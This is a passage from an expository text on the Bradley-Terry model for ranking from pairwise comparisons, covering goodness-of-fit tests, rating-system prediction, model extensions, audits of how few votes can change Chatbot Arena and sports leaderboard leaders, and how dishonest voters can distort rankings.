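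The usual alternative is a 1940 test by Kendall and Smith, which counts the triangles whose majorities form a cycle. Singh and Davidov compared it with the new test on simulated data with 30 items, ten outcomes per pair, and a cyclic part built from two overlapping triangles. The Kendall-Smith test detected the misfit in 8 per cent of runs, and the new test detected it in 82 per cent. Counting cycles does not measure how large each violation is, and it misses every violation that does not reverse a majority.

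The new test loses power when a few pairs receive most of the comparisons. In a simulation with one weak cyclic triangle among heavily compared pairs, the test detected the misfit 11 per cent of the time when it summed over all pairs. Restricting the sum to pairs with at least ten comparisons raised this to 68 per cent, because the rarely compared pairs had added mostly noise.

The test can also miss a small number of violations when there are many items. Let ψ² be the average squared cyclic part over all pairs, and σ² the variance of a single outcome. With k outcomes per pair, the average squared residual fluctuates by about 2σ²/(nk) by chance, so the test needs ψ² to be at least of that order. Singh and Davidov prove that, with k fixed and n growing, the test has power only if nψ² does not shrink to zero. If individual cycles have bounded strength, the number of cyclic triangles must grow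 at least as fast as the number of items for the test to detect them.

An analyst who knows in advance which items are suspect can test them separately, even with only one outcome per pair. In simulations with 200 items, six of them correctly marked as suspect, and a third of all pairs compared, this test detected the misfit 31 per cent of the time. The suspect items are usually unknown, however, and the researchers say that finding them may be as hard as detecting the misfit.

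Their real data cover nine National Basketball Association seasons, each with 30 teams. The test rejected the score-difference model at the 5 per cent level in every season, with p = 0.045 for 2023–24 and p below 0.001 for all the others. They then used a looser method, based on cycles of winners, to mark the teams involved in the misfit. A marked team had a 51 per cent chance of being marked the next season, and an unmarked team had a 39 per cent chance, so the teams marked in one season were a poor guide to those marked in the next.

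Votes need a different version, because a vote is a win or a loss and has no margin. Singh and Davidov sketch one that compares each pair's share of wins with its fitted BT probability. They add that it does not account for the binary nature of the data, and they call a more principled test an open problem. Meanwhile, an analyst can use Pearson's classical statistic,

Σ m_ij (share_ij – p_ij)² / [ p_ij (1 – p_ij) ],

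where the sum runs over compared pairs. When every compared pair has many votes and BT is true, it follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs minus n – 1. With few votes per pair, it is safer to simulate votes from the fitted model on the same schedule, refit each simulated set, and see how often the statistic exceeds the observed value. For a round robin of the four-item example, about 63 votes per pair, or 380 in all, give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the misfit at the 5 per cent level.

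None of these tests works on a comparison graph without loops. Such a graph has exactly n – 1 compared pairs, as many as there are free scores, so the fit reproduces every pair perfectly and the statistic is zero even when the model is wrong. Singh and Davidov prove this for their tests. The chain A – C – D – B, on which the fit wrongly ranked B above A, has no loops, so no test can flag this schedule, the worst in the example.

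Singh and Davidov also state that their tests can detect misfit only if the compared pairs contain an inconsistent triangle. This condition is too strict, because any loop of compared pairs provides a check. Adding votes on A and B to the chain closes a loop of four items that contains no triangle. The log-odds around it sum to –1.59 rather than the zero that BT requires, so the fit can no longer match every pair. The number of independent checks a schedule allows is the number of compared pairs minus (n – 1), which is worth computing before reporting that a model passed.

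### Eight datasets that reject the model

Tang and colleagues tested BT on professional tennis, the board game Renju, online chess, Go, Scrabble, StarCraft and Hearthstone, and on votes from the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena. The Go data cover 426,105 players, and the Arena data contain 1.49 million votes on 129 language models. Most pairs of human players never meet, so they looked for misfit by checking whether extra information improves the fit.

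1. Swap the order of the two players at random in each game, to remove any advantage of moving first.
2. Split the games at random into two halves and fit BT to the first half.
3. Fit BT to the second half, once as usual and once with two added features, the players' ratings from the first half.
4. Compare the two likelihoods. If BT is true, the added features can help only by chance.

This is a likelihood-ratio test, and it rejected BT in all eight datasets. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰ in five of them, below 10⁻⁴ for tennis and Hearthstone, and 0.001 for Chatbot Arena. For Arena and Hearthstone, however, the test did not reject BT with the standard features, and the researchers replaced them with others.

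The standard features have a flaw that may explain this. BT can already reproduce the difference between the two added ratings by adjusting its own scores, so only their sum is new. Once the order of the players is random, the first player is as likely to win as the second when the sum is high, so the sum cannot systematically improve the fit, whether BT is true or false. The very large statistics for the other datasets, such as 2,020 for chess, must therefore have another cause. The fits, which have up to 426,105 parameters, may have stopped before reaching their maximum.

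The replacement features avoid this problem. They give each item i two numbers, u_i and v_i, estimated from the first half, and add the products u_i v_j and u_j v_i to the model. The difference between these products can describe a cycle, which BT cannot represent. The rejections for Arena and Hearthstone are therefore the better evidence that real votes depart from BT.

A further test replaced the first-half ratings with each player's running Elo rating just before the game. With the larger of two Elo step sizes, it rejected BT in all eight datasets. With the smaller step, it did not reject BT for Renju (p = 0.23) or StarCraft (p = 0.12). Running ratings change over time, so this test would also reject if BT held at every moment but players improved or declined. A rejection is therefore evidence against a single fixed set of scores, the kind most published rankings report.

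### Why a rejected model can still predict well

With 1.49 million votes, a test can give a small p-value even when the departures from the model are too small to matter in practice. Tang and colleagues therefore also measured how well several rating systems predicted each game from the games before it. The loss for a game is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, so always predicting 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.693. The table shows the average loss in six of the datasets, and a lower loss is better.

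| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

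TrueSkill resembles Elo but uses a Gaussian curve and tracks the uncertainty in each rating. Elo2k gives each player two lists of four numbers instead of a single rating, so it can represent cycles. Pairwise predicts a game from the two players' past results against each other, starting from an imaginary record of five wins each.

Systems with one rating per player did best in every dataset except Hearthstone. Elo2k beat plain Elo on Go (0.637 against 0.644) and very slightly on chess, but TrueSkill beat both. In Chatbot Arena, allowing for cycles brought no gain, despite the huge number of votes. BT's error there seems real but small, at least in the form that Elo2k can capture.

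Tang and colleagues explain this by dividing a system's total loss in two. One part is the loss of the best fixed model of its kind, chosen with hindsight. The other is regret, the extra loss from having to learn that model while making predictions. A richer model lowers the first part but has more to learn, so its regret is larger. With few games per player, regret dominates and simple models have lower total loss.

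Elo's average regret is at most a constant times √(n/T) after T games among n players. The bound follows from a general theorem on gradient descent with convex losses, and it needs no assumption about how the results arise. Elo2k's loss is not convex, so the theorem does not cover it. The bound is too loose to be of much numerical use. With the researchers' constants, it allows a regret of about 2.7 per chess game, while predicting 50% for every game gives a loss of only 0.693. Their simulations, which drew 100,000 games from transitive matrices that violate BT, are better evidence. Elo did well among 1,000 players, but among 100 players, who each played ten times as many games, the richer models could overtake it. The same pattern appeared in real data, where Elo2k beat Elo on a dense subset of Go with 480 players and about 2,150 games per player.

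In the same simulations, systems that predicted better also ordered more pairs correctly. This gives only limited support to a published ranking, because with real data the loss can be measured only on the pairs scheduled for comparison. On the chain, the predictions for those pairs were perfect, but the ranking was wrong.

### Balancing the schedule and counting wins

If only the order matters, the most direct response to a failed test is to compare every pair equally often. Under strong transitivity, this guarantees the right order, as the previous section showed. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of items. The 129 models in Chatbot Arena form 8,256 pairs, so 1.49 million votes, spread evenly, would have given each pair about 180. The chess data contain 11.6 million games among 185,000 players, who form 17 billion pairs, so no organizer could have every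 pair play equally often.

An analyst can balance existing data by weighting each vote by one over the number of votes on its pair, provided every pair has at least one vote. A pair with three votes then counts as much as a pair with three thousand, so the result is noisier than a planned round robin of the same size. Even a fully balanced schedule can leave the fitted probabilities wrong.

With a balanced schedule, the analyst can drop BT and count wins. Shah and Wainwright (2018), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove how well this works. They give each pair r chances of a comparison, each of which takes place with probability p, so that every pair receives k = rp votes on average. They define the true ranking as the order of average win rates against all items, counting 1/2 against itself. Counting wins then finds the correct set of top items, with probability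 at least 1 – 1/n¹⁴, if the average win rates just above and just below the cut differ by at least

8 √( log n / (nk) ).

If every pair of neighbours in the ranking differs by this much, counting recovers the whole order with probability at least 1 − 1/n¹³. No method can reliably find the top set if the gap is below one seventh of the square root, even when the votes follow the BT model, so the gap that counting needs is within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

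That constant is large. The guarantee requires about 1,180 votes per pair to separate the top ten of 100 items when the gap at the cut is 0.05, while the lower bound rules out success only below about 0.4 votes per pair. The result is more useful for showing that halving the gap quadruples the number of votes required.

The proof assumes neither BT nor any form of transitivity, but this robustness comes partly from how Shah and Wainwright define the true ranking. They rank the item with the highest average win rate first, even if another item would win a majority of votes against each rival.

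The sampling assumption is just as important, because counting does not correct for which opponents an item faced. If each link of the chain A – C – D – B receives 100 votes, the expected totals are 100 wins for C, 90 for B, 60 for A and 50 for D. Counting puts C first only because it played twice as often as A and B. Dividing by the number of votes gives the order B, A, C, D, which still puts the wrong item first. Replacing BT with a count can therefore make the ranking worse when the schedule is uneven.

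### Changing the model

Another option is to keep one score per item but drop the logistic curve. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) learns the curve from the data, requiring only that a larger score difference never lowers the predicted chance of winning and that the two items' chances add up to 1. The method starts from an ordinary BT fit and sorts the pairs by score difference. Wherever a larger difference goes with a lower win rate, it pools the neighbouring pairs and replaces their rates with the average. It then refits the scores to the new curve and repeats.

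No round increases the training error, but the problem is no longer convex, so the procedure may not reach the best solution. Too many rounds overfit the data, so Yamasaki chooses the number by ten-fold cross-validation. The learned curve has flat stretches, which can produce exact ties, so the final ranking uses average predicted win rates instead of the raw scores.

Yamasaki tried the method on one season each of Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis. It improved the ranking measure in most cases, partly by declaring ties where there were too few data to separate two competitors. For football and baseball, it improved predicted win probabilities only when the training set was small. For tennis, where the 457 players had met in only 2,522 of 104,196 possible pairings, it improved them over a wider range of training sizes. Yamasaki attributes similar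 gains in simulations to plain BT overfitting scarce data, so the gains on small training sets are not evidence of misspecification.

A monotone curve can reproduce the whole four-item matrix exactly. One solution gives A, B, C and D scores of 2.1, 2, 1 and 0, with a curve that is flat at 0.60 for differences from 1 to 1.1 and reaches 0.90 at a difference of 2. But the model cannot represent cycles or any other matrix that violates strong transitivity. It also does not correct the ranking in the chain example. When the procedure starts from the BT fit, which already matches all three observed pairs, it has no error left to reduce. It keeps B first and predicts that B beats A 76 per cent of the time, instead of BT's 80. Other monotone curves fit the same votes with A first, so the votes alone do not determine the order, and BT gives a definite answer only because it assumes the shape of the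 curve.

The model needs a cyclic part to represent cycles. Okahara and colleagues add one to the Bradley-Terry log-odds and estimate both parts together with a Bayesian method. For n items, the cyclic part has (n – 1)(n – 2)/2 free dimensions, which is 36 for ten items and 4,851 for a hundred. A prior pulls each dimension towards zero unless the votes strongly support a nonzero value.

In simulations with ten items and 20 votes per pair, 95 per cent intervals from a Bayesian version of plain BT contained the true log-odds only 36 per cent of the time. Adding the cyclic part raised this to 93 per cent and made the intervals about twice as wide. The simulations favoured the model with the cyclic part, because that part typically made up more than half of the simulated pattern, compared with 10 per cent in the four-item example.

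Okahara and colleagues also analysed 10,693 fights among ten canaries, recorded in 1936 and 1937. Males generally dominated females, but females tended to dominate their own mates in the breeding season. The cyclic part made up 43 per cent of the estimated pattern, even though this version of the model included sex and mating as explanatory variables. Every posterior sample (a set of values drawn from those the data make plausible) violated weak transitivity. Under a strict limit on false claims, the method produced no ranking and identified only the pairs in which one bird was clearly dominant. In a second dataset, with 503 encounters among nine guanacos, the probability of weak transitivity was 0.63. About 14 encounters per pair were too few to determine whether a consistent order existed.

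The method needs votes on every pair, because the cyclic part of an uncompared pair can take any value without affecting the fit. The model's estimate for such a pair therefore depends on the prior. The main step also takes time roughly proportional to n⁶, where n is the number of items, so doubling n makes it take about 64 times as long.

### Reporting a score that does not assume a model

The remaining option is to estimate a quantity that is meaningful whether or not BT is true. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* defines a ranking score as any known function of the pairwise probabilities. Examples include the average win rate, a Rank Centrality score, and the least-squares projection described in the previous section. Any machine-learning model can estimate the probabilities, for instance from the prompt that the two chatbots answered. The framework then corrects for the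 bias that errors in those estimates would cause in the scores, which makes valid confidence intervals possible.

A failed BT test does not invalidate such a score, but the analyst must then choose among scores that can disagree. Even methods with the same name can return different scores. The version of Rank Centrality in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* divides each item's step probabilities by that item's own total instead of by a common d_max. For BT scores in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, it returns about 2.1 : 2 : 1.5. The order is the same, but the ratios no longer give the odds that one item beats another.

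The method also requires that every pair have a positive chance of being compared for every kind of prompt, and that the choice of pair depend only on information the analyst has recorded. Rarely compared pairs widen the confidence intervals. If a pair has no chance of being compared, as with A and B on the chain, the data do not identify the average win rate of either item without a further assumption.

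## Measuring how few votes hold a ranking up

The first place in a ranking can depend on a handful of votes even when the ranking passes every test of fit. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces an audit for this. The user picks a cut in the ranking, such as the line below first place or below fifth. The audit then searches for a small set of votes whose removal would make an item above the cut change places with one below it. A ranking is robust at level α for that cut if removing a share α or less of the votes can never cause such a swap.

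Trying every set of votes is impossible because a dataset of 57,477 votes has more than 10¹⁹⁴ possible sets of 57 votes, or 0.1 per cent of the total, according to MIT News (2026). The audit instead combines an approximate search with an exact check. It handled about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer.

### How the audit finds the votes

The group above the cut changes only if an item in it falls below an item outside it, so the audit needs to check only pairs with one item on each side of the cut. With 64 items and a cut below fifth place, there are 5 × 59 = 295 such pairs.

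1. Fit BT to all the votes.
2. Sort the pairs that straddle the cut by the gap between their scores, smallest first.
3. For the first pair, estimate how far removing each vote would shrink the gap. Votes on other pairs count too.
4. Remove the votes with the largest estimates, up to the permitted number.
5. Refit BT to the remaining votes. If the two items have changed places, stop and report the removed votes. If not, go on to the next pair.

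Step 3 relies on a first-order expansion. Each vote starts with a weight of 1, and the audit calculates how fast the scores change as that weight falls, then assumes that they keep changing at the same rate until it reaches 0. For a vote between a and c, let y be 1 if a won and 0 if c won, and let p be the fitted probability that a wins. Removing the vote changes the log-scores by about

Δθ ≈ –(y – p) H⁻¹ x,

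where x is a list with 1 for a, –1 for c and 0 for everyone else. The matrix H is the sum of p(1 – p) x xᵀ over all votes, with one item's score fixed so that H has an inverse. The influence of the vote on a gap is the change in one item's score minus the change in the other's.

The factor y – p measures how surprising the vote was. Removing an item's loss to an opponent it should beat 90 per cent of the time raises its score 1.8 times as far as removing a loss to an equal. The factor H⁻¹ shrinks as votes accumulate, so a single vote matters less for an item with a long record. Huang and colleagues print the formula with an extra factor of p(1 – p), which would give upsets too little influence. The decisive votes they found are upsets, so the extra factor is probably only a misprint. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin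 and Karimi, 2026) gives the version above.

Suppose a ranking has only two items, which have met 1,000 times, and one leads by 531 to 469. The gap between their scores is log(531/469) = 0.124, and each of the leader's wins has an influence of 1/531, so the expansion predicts that removing 66 of those wins closes the gap. Removing 63 is enough to reverse the ranking, since it leaves the leader with 468 wins against 469.

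Any flip the audit reports is certain, because step 5 refits the model without the removed votes. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT News that users don't have to trust the theory behind the approximation, since they can drop the listed votes and rerun the ranking themselves. A pass is less certain, because the expansion scores votes one at a time and some votes matter much more together than separately, which statisticians call masking. For example, if an item has won 98 of 100 votes against its only opponent, the expansion predicts that removing both losses raises the log-odds by 1, but the refit without them has no finite solution. When these estimates are wrong, the search can remove the wrong votes and miss a small set that would have changed the ranking.

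A ranking can be wrong even if removing a small set of votes cannot change it. Suppose each link of the earlier chain A – C – D – B has 100 votes in the true proportions. The fit puts B first, although A is better. The audit has to remove 41 of the 300 votes, nearly 14 per cent, to move A above B, so the wrong leader counts as very robust. The audit measures how firmly the votes support the fitted order, and an uneven schedule of comparisons can lead the votes to strongly support a wrong order.

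### Nine datasets

Huang and colleagues applied the audit to seven sets of votes on language models and two sports datasets. Most of the votes come from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots, where users write their own prompts. MT-bench uses 80 prepared questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. In two datasets, a language model was the judge. The fourth column of the table gives the number of votes whose removal replaced the leader.

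| Dataset | Judges | Votes or games | Removals for a new leader | Share | Removals with interval-based ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 57,477 | 2 | 0.0035% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | – |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | People | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | People | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
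| Search Arena | People | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 40 |
| ATP tennis | – | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | – |
| MT-bench | People | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

The top two models in the Chatbot Arena data are GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview, versions of GPT-4 from the winter of 2023–24. By September 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* was listing new GPT-6 models, so the audit can't show which model leads today.

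Both decisive votes are losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models. One user asked how to write Python classes that others could install with the tool pip, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b, although it broke off in mid-word. Another asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a student's CV. That user preferred a list from Stripedhyena-nous-7b, most of whose ideas had no particular connection to C++. Without these two losses, GPT-4-0125-preview rises from second place to first. (Huang and colleagues contradict themselves about which version led originally, but removing a model's losses can only help it.)

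The researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, a later model from the same company as GPT-4, and it rated the GPT-4 answers clearly better. Broderick suggested to MIT News that the voters may have misclicked, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better. This doesn't show that GPT-4-0125-preview deserved first place, because the audit tends by design to select upsets, and it covered only votes that had held the second-placed model back. GPT-4-1106-preview may well have odd losses of its own, and removing those too might restore the original order.

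In each of the Chatbot Arena audits, every removed vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places. The number of removals varied a great deal with the position of the cut:

| Cut below place | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removals, human judges | 2 | 29 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Removals, AI judge | 9 | 24 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that neither human nor AI judges give systematically more fragile rankings. They count the human votes as slightly more sensitive at every cut except the third, but at tenth place this is only because one vote is a smaller share of the 57,477 human votes than of the 49,938 AI votes. On MT-bench, the AI-judged ranking was more sensitive.

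One suggested explanation for why MT-bench is more robust than the other language-model datasets is that it has expert judges and carefully written questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because changing the ranking in the AI-judged version also required removing 40 of only 2,400 votes. MT-bench also compares just six models, while Chatbot Arena compares 64, and a shorter list is less likely to have two nearly equal models at the top.

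### How to read the percentage

A figure such as 0.0035 per cent depends on how many votes the dataset contains, including votes that don't involve the two leaders. In the example of 531 wins to 469, the difference between wins and losses has a standard error of about √1,000 = 31.6. The lead of 62 votes is therefore about 1.96 standard errors, just significant at the 5 per cent level. Overturning it requires removing 63 of the leader's wins, or 6.3 per cent of the votes between the two items. If those 1,000 votes belong to a dataset of 57,477, the same 63 removals are only 0.11 per cent of the total.

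More generally, suppose two nearly equal items have met m times and one has won a share p of the votes. It leads by (2p – 1)m votes, so overturning it takes a share of about 2p – 1 of their direct votes. In standard errors, the lead is about (2p – 1)√m. The first quantity depends only on how close the items are, while the second also grows with the number of votes. Three examples show how far they can diverge:

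| Direct result | Lead in standard errors | Removals needed | Share of direct votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 8 | 0.9 | 5 | 25% |
| 531 to 469 | 2.0 | 63 | 6.3% |
| 504,000 to 496,000 | 8.0 | 8,001 | 0.8% |

The first result looks the most robust even though it could easily be luck, and the last looks the most fragile even though it almost certainly reflects a real but tiny difference. In their slides, Huang and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb from earlier work by Broderick and others that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1 per cent of the data changes it. By that rule, the last result is questionable but the first is not.

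Small datasets also pass the rule too easily. For the tennis data, 1 per cent of 278 matches allows only two removals, so the ranking of the ten players passes even though removing six matches changes who comes first. Large datasets can fail too easily, because they often contain many votes between other items. It is more informative to report the number of removals, the number of votes that involve the two items, and the lead in standard errors.

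### Sampling error, worst-case removal and false votes

A bootstrap interval estimates how much an item's score would vary if a new set of similar votes came in, provided that the votes are independent. To compute it, an analyst refits the scores to many resamples of the same size as the dataset, drawn with replacement, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the item's scores. In the audit, the analyst instead searches the existing votes for the most damaging removal. This does not require the votes to be independent, but it does not estimate how likely that damage is.

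To compare random with worst-case removal, Huang and colleagues removed a random 1 per cent of the votes, 100 times per dataset. In eight of the nine datasets, the leader stayed first every time. In the ninth, the human votes on Chatbot Arena, it stayed first in 77 per cent of the trials, and in 97 per cent when they removed only 0.1 per cent of the votes. They describe the rankings as stable under random removal but extremely sensitive to worst-case removal.

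Their random trials, however, are a weak test of sampling error. Removing 1 per cent of the votes at random typically shifts a gap by only a tenth of its standard error. A lead of 0.3 standard errors, which is far from significant, would usually hold in all 100 trials. On Chatbot Arena, a leader that loses first place in 23 per cent of the trials must lead by only about 0.07 standard errors. A bootstrap would put the second model first in about 47 per cent of its resamples, so an ordinary interval for the gap would already have shown that the two models had nearly equal claims to first place.

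The audit's results are therefore more interesting for the interval-based ranks that Chatbot Arena used at the time. In this system, a model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so models that the votes cannot separate may share first place. Changing the group that shared first place took 29 removals on Chatbot Arena instead of two, and 160 on Webdev Arena instead of 18 (last column of the first table).

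These counts still don't show that a few votes can reverse a significant result. Huang and colleagues count any change in the group sharing first place, and on Chatbot Arena, Vision Arena and Search Arena, one more model joined that group. Joining a tie can be easier than taking the lead, which explains why Search Arena needed only 25 removals under this system but 61 under the other. Because every interval has an endpoint, a model just outside the group will always need only a few votes to enter it.

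Intervals also have problems as a way to judge ranks. A rank jumps whenever two scores cross, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the usual justification for the bootstrap fails at ties. That paper, which studies benchmark tasks instead of votes, draws resamples smaller than the full dataset and reports how often each model takes each rank. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is also too cautious a test of whether two scores differ. If the scores have independent errors with the same standard error s, their 95 per cent intervals stop overlapping only at a gap of 3.9s, although a gap of 2.8s is significant. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) avoids this by building intervals for the score differences and deriving the possible ranks from those.

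Intervals of this kind don't account for a misspecified model. *AnyRank* (2026) constructs a case in which more data increases the bootstrap confidence in a wrong BT ranking, as happened in Tang and colleagues' five-player example.

The number of removals is also not the number of false votes a cheat would need. A cheat adds votes, usually cannot delete other people's, and may not be able to choose which items to vote on. Some websites also filter out suspicious votes. Removing two votes was enough to change the leader on Chatbot Arena, but two dishonest users might not have been able to do so.

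### A second audit

Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the exercise on seven datasets and extended it to reversed and added votes. They used the same influence formula, with a correction for how removing or adding a vote changes H, and also refit the model after making the changes. The table compares the number of changes each group needed to replace the leader.

| Dataset | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
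|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| MT-bench, people | 92 | 92 | 46 |

The two audits agree on three datasets, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues do not explain the differences on the others. Where the counts differ, the smaller one is the better estimate of fragility, because a refit confirmed that it was enough to change the ranking. The count of 179 removals for Webdev Arena looks wrong beside the 12 reversals. Reversing a vote changes its result by one point, while removing it takes away only the surprise, the gap between the actual and predicted result. That gap is between 0.5 and 1 when the match was even or the result was unexpected. The number of removals should therefore be between one and two times the number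 of reversals, as it is in every other row.

Adding votes was less effective. Nine extra votes changed the leader in the human-judged Chatbot Arena data, but adding votes equal to 5 per cent of the dataset did not change the leader in MT-bench, Vision Arena or Webdev Arena.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model must end up significantly ahead, with its whole interval above its rival's. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as just reversing the order. For places 22 and 23 on Chatbot Arena, the number of removals rose from two to 19. They chose the cut in each dataset that was closest to meeting this test at the start, so the figures describe a weak point in each ranking rather than a typical one.

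The overall ranking is much harder to change than any single position in it. After the 30 most damaging reversals on Chatbot Arena, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was still about 0.985, and after 30 removals it was about 0.994. Random changes barely affected it. On the sparse tennis data, 30 reversals lowered tau almost to zero, but those were more than a tenth of all the matches.

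Removing a whole model had larger effects. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, and with it 6.2 per cent of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one by ten places. An organizer who plans to retire a model can check how the other ranks would change before deleting its votes.

### Is it only a matter of near-ties?

If two items are almost equal, a few votes will decide their order under any method, including a simple count. A sceptic could therefore object that the audit only detects close contests. Huang and colleagues accept much of this objection. They find that rankings with small score gaps tend to be sensitive, and they attribute the NBA result to closely matched teams at the top.

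To see how much the gap matters, they deleted every vote involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena. Replacing the leader then took 38 removals instead of two. With the models in places two to five gone, it took 63, or about 0.1 per cent of the original votes, and they call the ranking "still remarkably sensitive". But it also takes 63 removals to overturn a just-significant lead in 1,000 direct votes. A lead can therefore have ordinary statistical support even if removing a small percentage of a large dataset would overturn it.

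According to the abstract of a keynote on *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, the sensitivity comes from the ratio of signal to noise, persists as data accumulate, and does not depend on whether the model is misspecified. The formula for direct votes also shows that more data do not remove the problem. If one item truly wins 50.4 per cent of the time, removing about 0.8 per cent of the votes will reverse the order however many votes come in, because more votes make it more certain that the item is better but do not change how often it truly wins.

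Whether this matters depends on how people will use the ranking. Broderick worries that a firm may choose a language model because it came first, and then use it on tasks that differ somewhat from the prompts in the dataset. A lead of 0.8 percentage points might disappear on those tasks, even if it is highly significant for the original prompts. The audit can warn such a user, although the predicted win rate gives much the same warning more directly. The list of influential votes is harder to replace, because it lets an organizer check a few dozen votes for errors instead of tens of thousands. To be fair, the organizer should check the votes that helped the leader as well as those that hurt it.

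Huang and colleagues recommend that organizers run the audit before publishing a ranking, and they suggest three ways to collect better votes:

- Ask voters how confident they are, and give confident votes more weight.
- Filter out prompts that do not separate the models, and send specialized ones to people who can judge the answers.
- Have mediators check the quality of the votes, and compare models within narrower categories of prompt.

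They did not test whether any of these makes a ranking more robust. The first could make it less robust, because giving some votes more weight also increases the influence of each of those votes.

### How the Arena leaderboard now reports ranks

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, has changed its method since collecting the votes in these audits. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) confirms that the website fits BT and only scales the result to Elo's range, although people often call the scores Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a lead of ten points corresponds to winning 51.4 per cent of votes.

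The calculation runs on Arena-Rank, an open-source package that LMArena released to replace its older code. The package computes confidence intervals from a formula instead of the bootstrap, which helps make it more than thirty times faster. It also reweights the data so that models with fewer votes are treated fairly. When BT is misspecified, such weights can also shift the scores.

In November 2025, the website replaced its interval-based ranks with two figures. The raw rank is a model's place in the order of scores, with no ties. The rank spread is a range from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. Arena defines the ends of the range as follows:

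- The best rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose lower endpoint is above this model's upper endpoint.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper endpoint is above this model's lower endpoint.

Suppose three models have these intervals:

| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1490–1510 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1492 | 1486–1498 | 2 | 1–2 |
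| C | 1480 | 1475–1485 | 3 | 3–3 |

The old system would have ranked both A and B first, because it showed only the best rank in each model's spread. The new one shows a single leader, and readers have to notice for themselves that the spreads of A and B overlap, which Arena defines as a tie. The raw rank alone is the kind of ranking that two votes could change in the first audit. The spread is a better guide, although it has no exact probability. If each interval has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true score, about five in a hundred will miss, and each miss can distort the spreads of several models.

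Arena has also changed which votes it counts. In September 2025, it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns and marking a score as preliminary if the model had been tested anonymously before its release and had not received enough new votes. In January 2026, it began applying its filters more consistently across all votes, and it reported that this changed the rankings only slightly.

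Since May 2026, the leaderboard has included votes from one-to-one chats, 10 per cent of which Arena turns partway through into contests between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that users in these contests favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. It now estimates both biases as extra terms in the BT fit for text, vision, search and document tasks. Arena expects the additional votes to narrow the intervals and stabilize the ranks sooner. The votes will reduce sampling error, but they cannot increase the true difference between two nearly equal models.

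## What careless and dishonest voters can do to a ranking

Careless and dishonest voters add bad votes to a dataset, whereas the audits in the previous section removed genuine votes from a finished one. The harm these voters do depends on what they know, whether they coordinate, and what share of the votes on each pair they cast.

### Four kinds of bad voter

Suppose an honest voter picks the stronger item of a pair with probability p. Researchers have studied four kinds of voter who do something else. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

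- Random voters choose by coin toss. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, call them apathetic, because nothing rewards them for voting carefully.
- Mirrored voters cast the opposite of an honest vote, so they pick the stronger item with probability 1 – p. Datar and colleagues trace this model to a 2017 paper by Suh and others.
- Opposite-weight voters know the order of the true scores and always pick the weaker item.
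- Byzantine voters, as described earlier, can vote in any way and collude. Datar and colleagues let them know even the true scores and every honest vote.

Datar and colleagues also assume that any voter, honest or not, always gives the same answer about the same pair, so repeating a question to a suspect voter provides no new information.

### A share of voters is not a share of votes

Guarantees for robust methods often require a limit on the share of dishonest voters, F/K, where K is the number of voters and F the number of dishonest (Byzantine) ones. Datar and colleagues choose the voters for each pair at random, so the dishonest share of the votes on a pair stays close to F/K. But on an open website, people decide how often to vote. If 1 per cent of users are dishonest and each votes twenty times as often as an honest user, they cast about 17 per cent of the votes.

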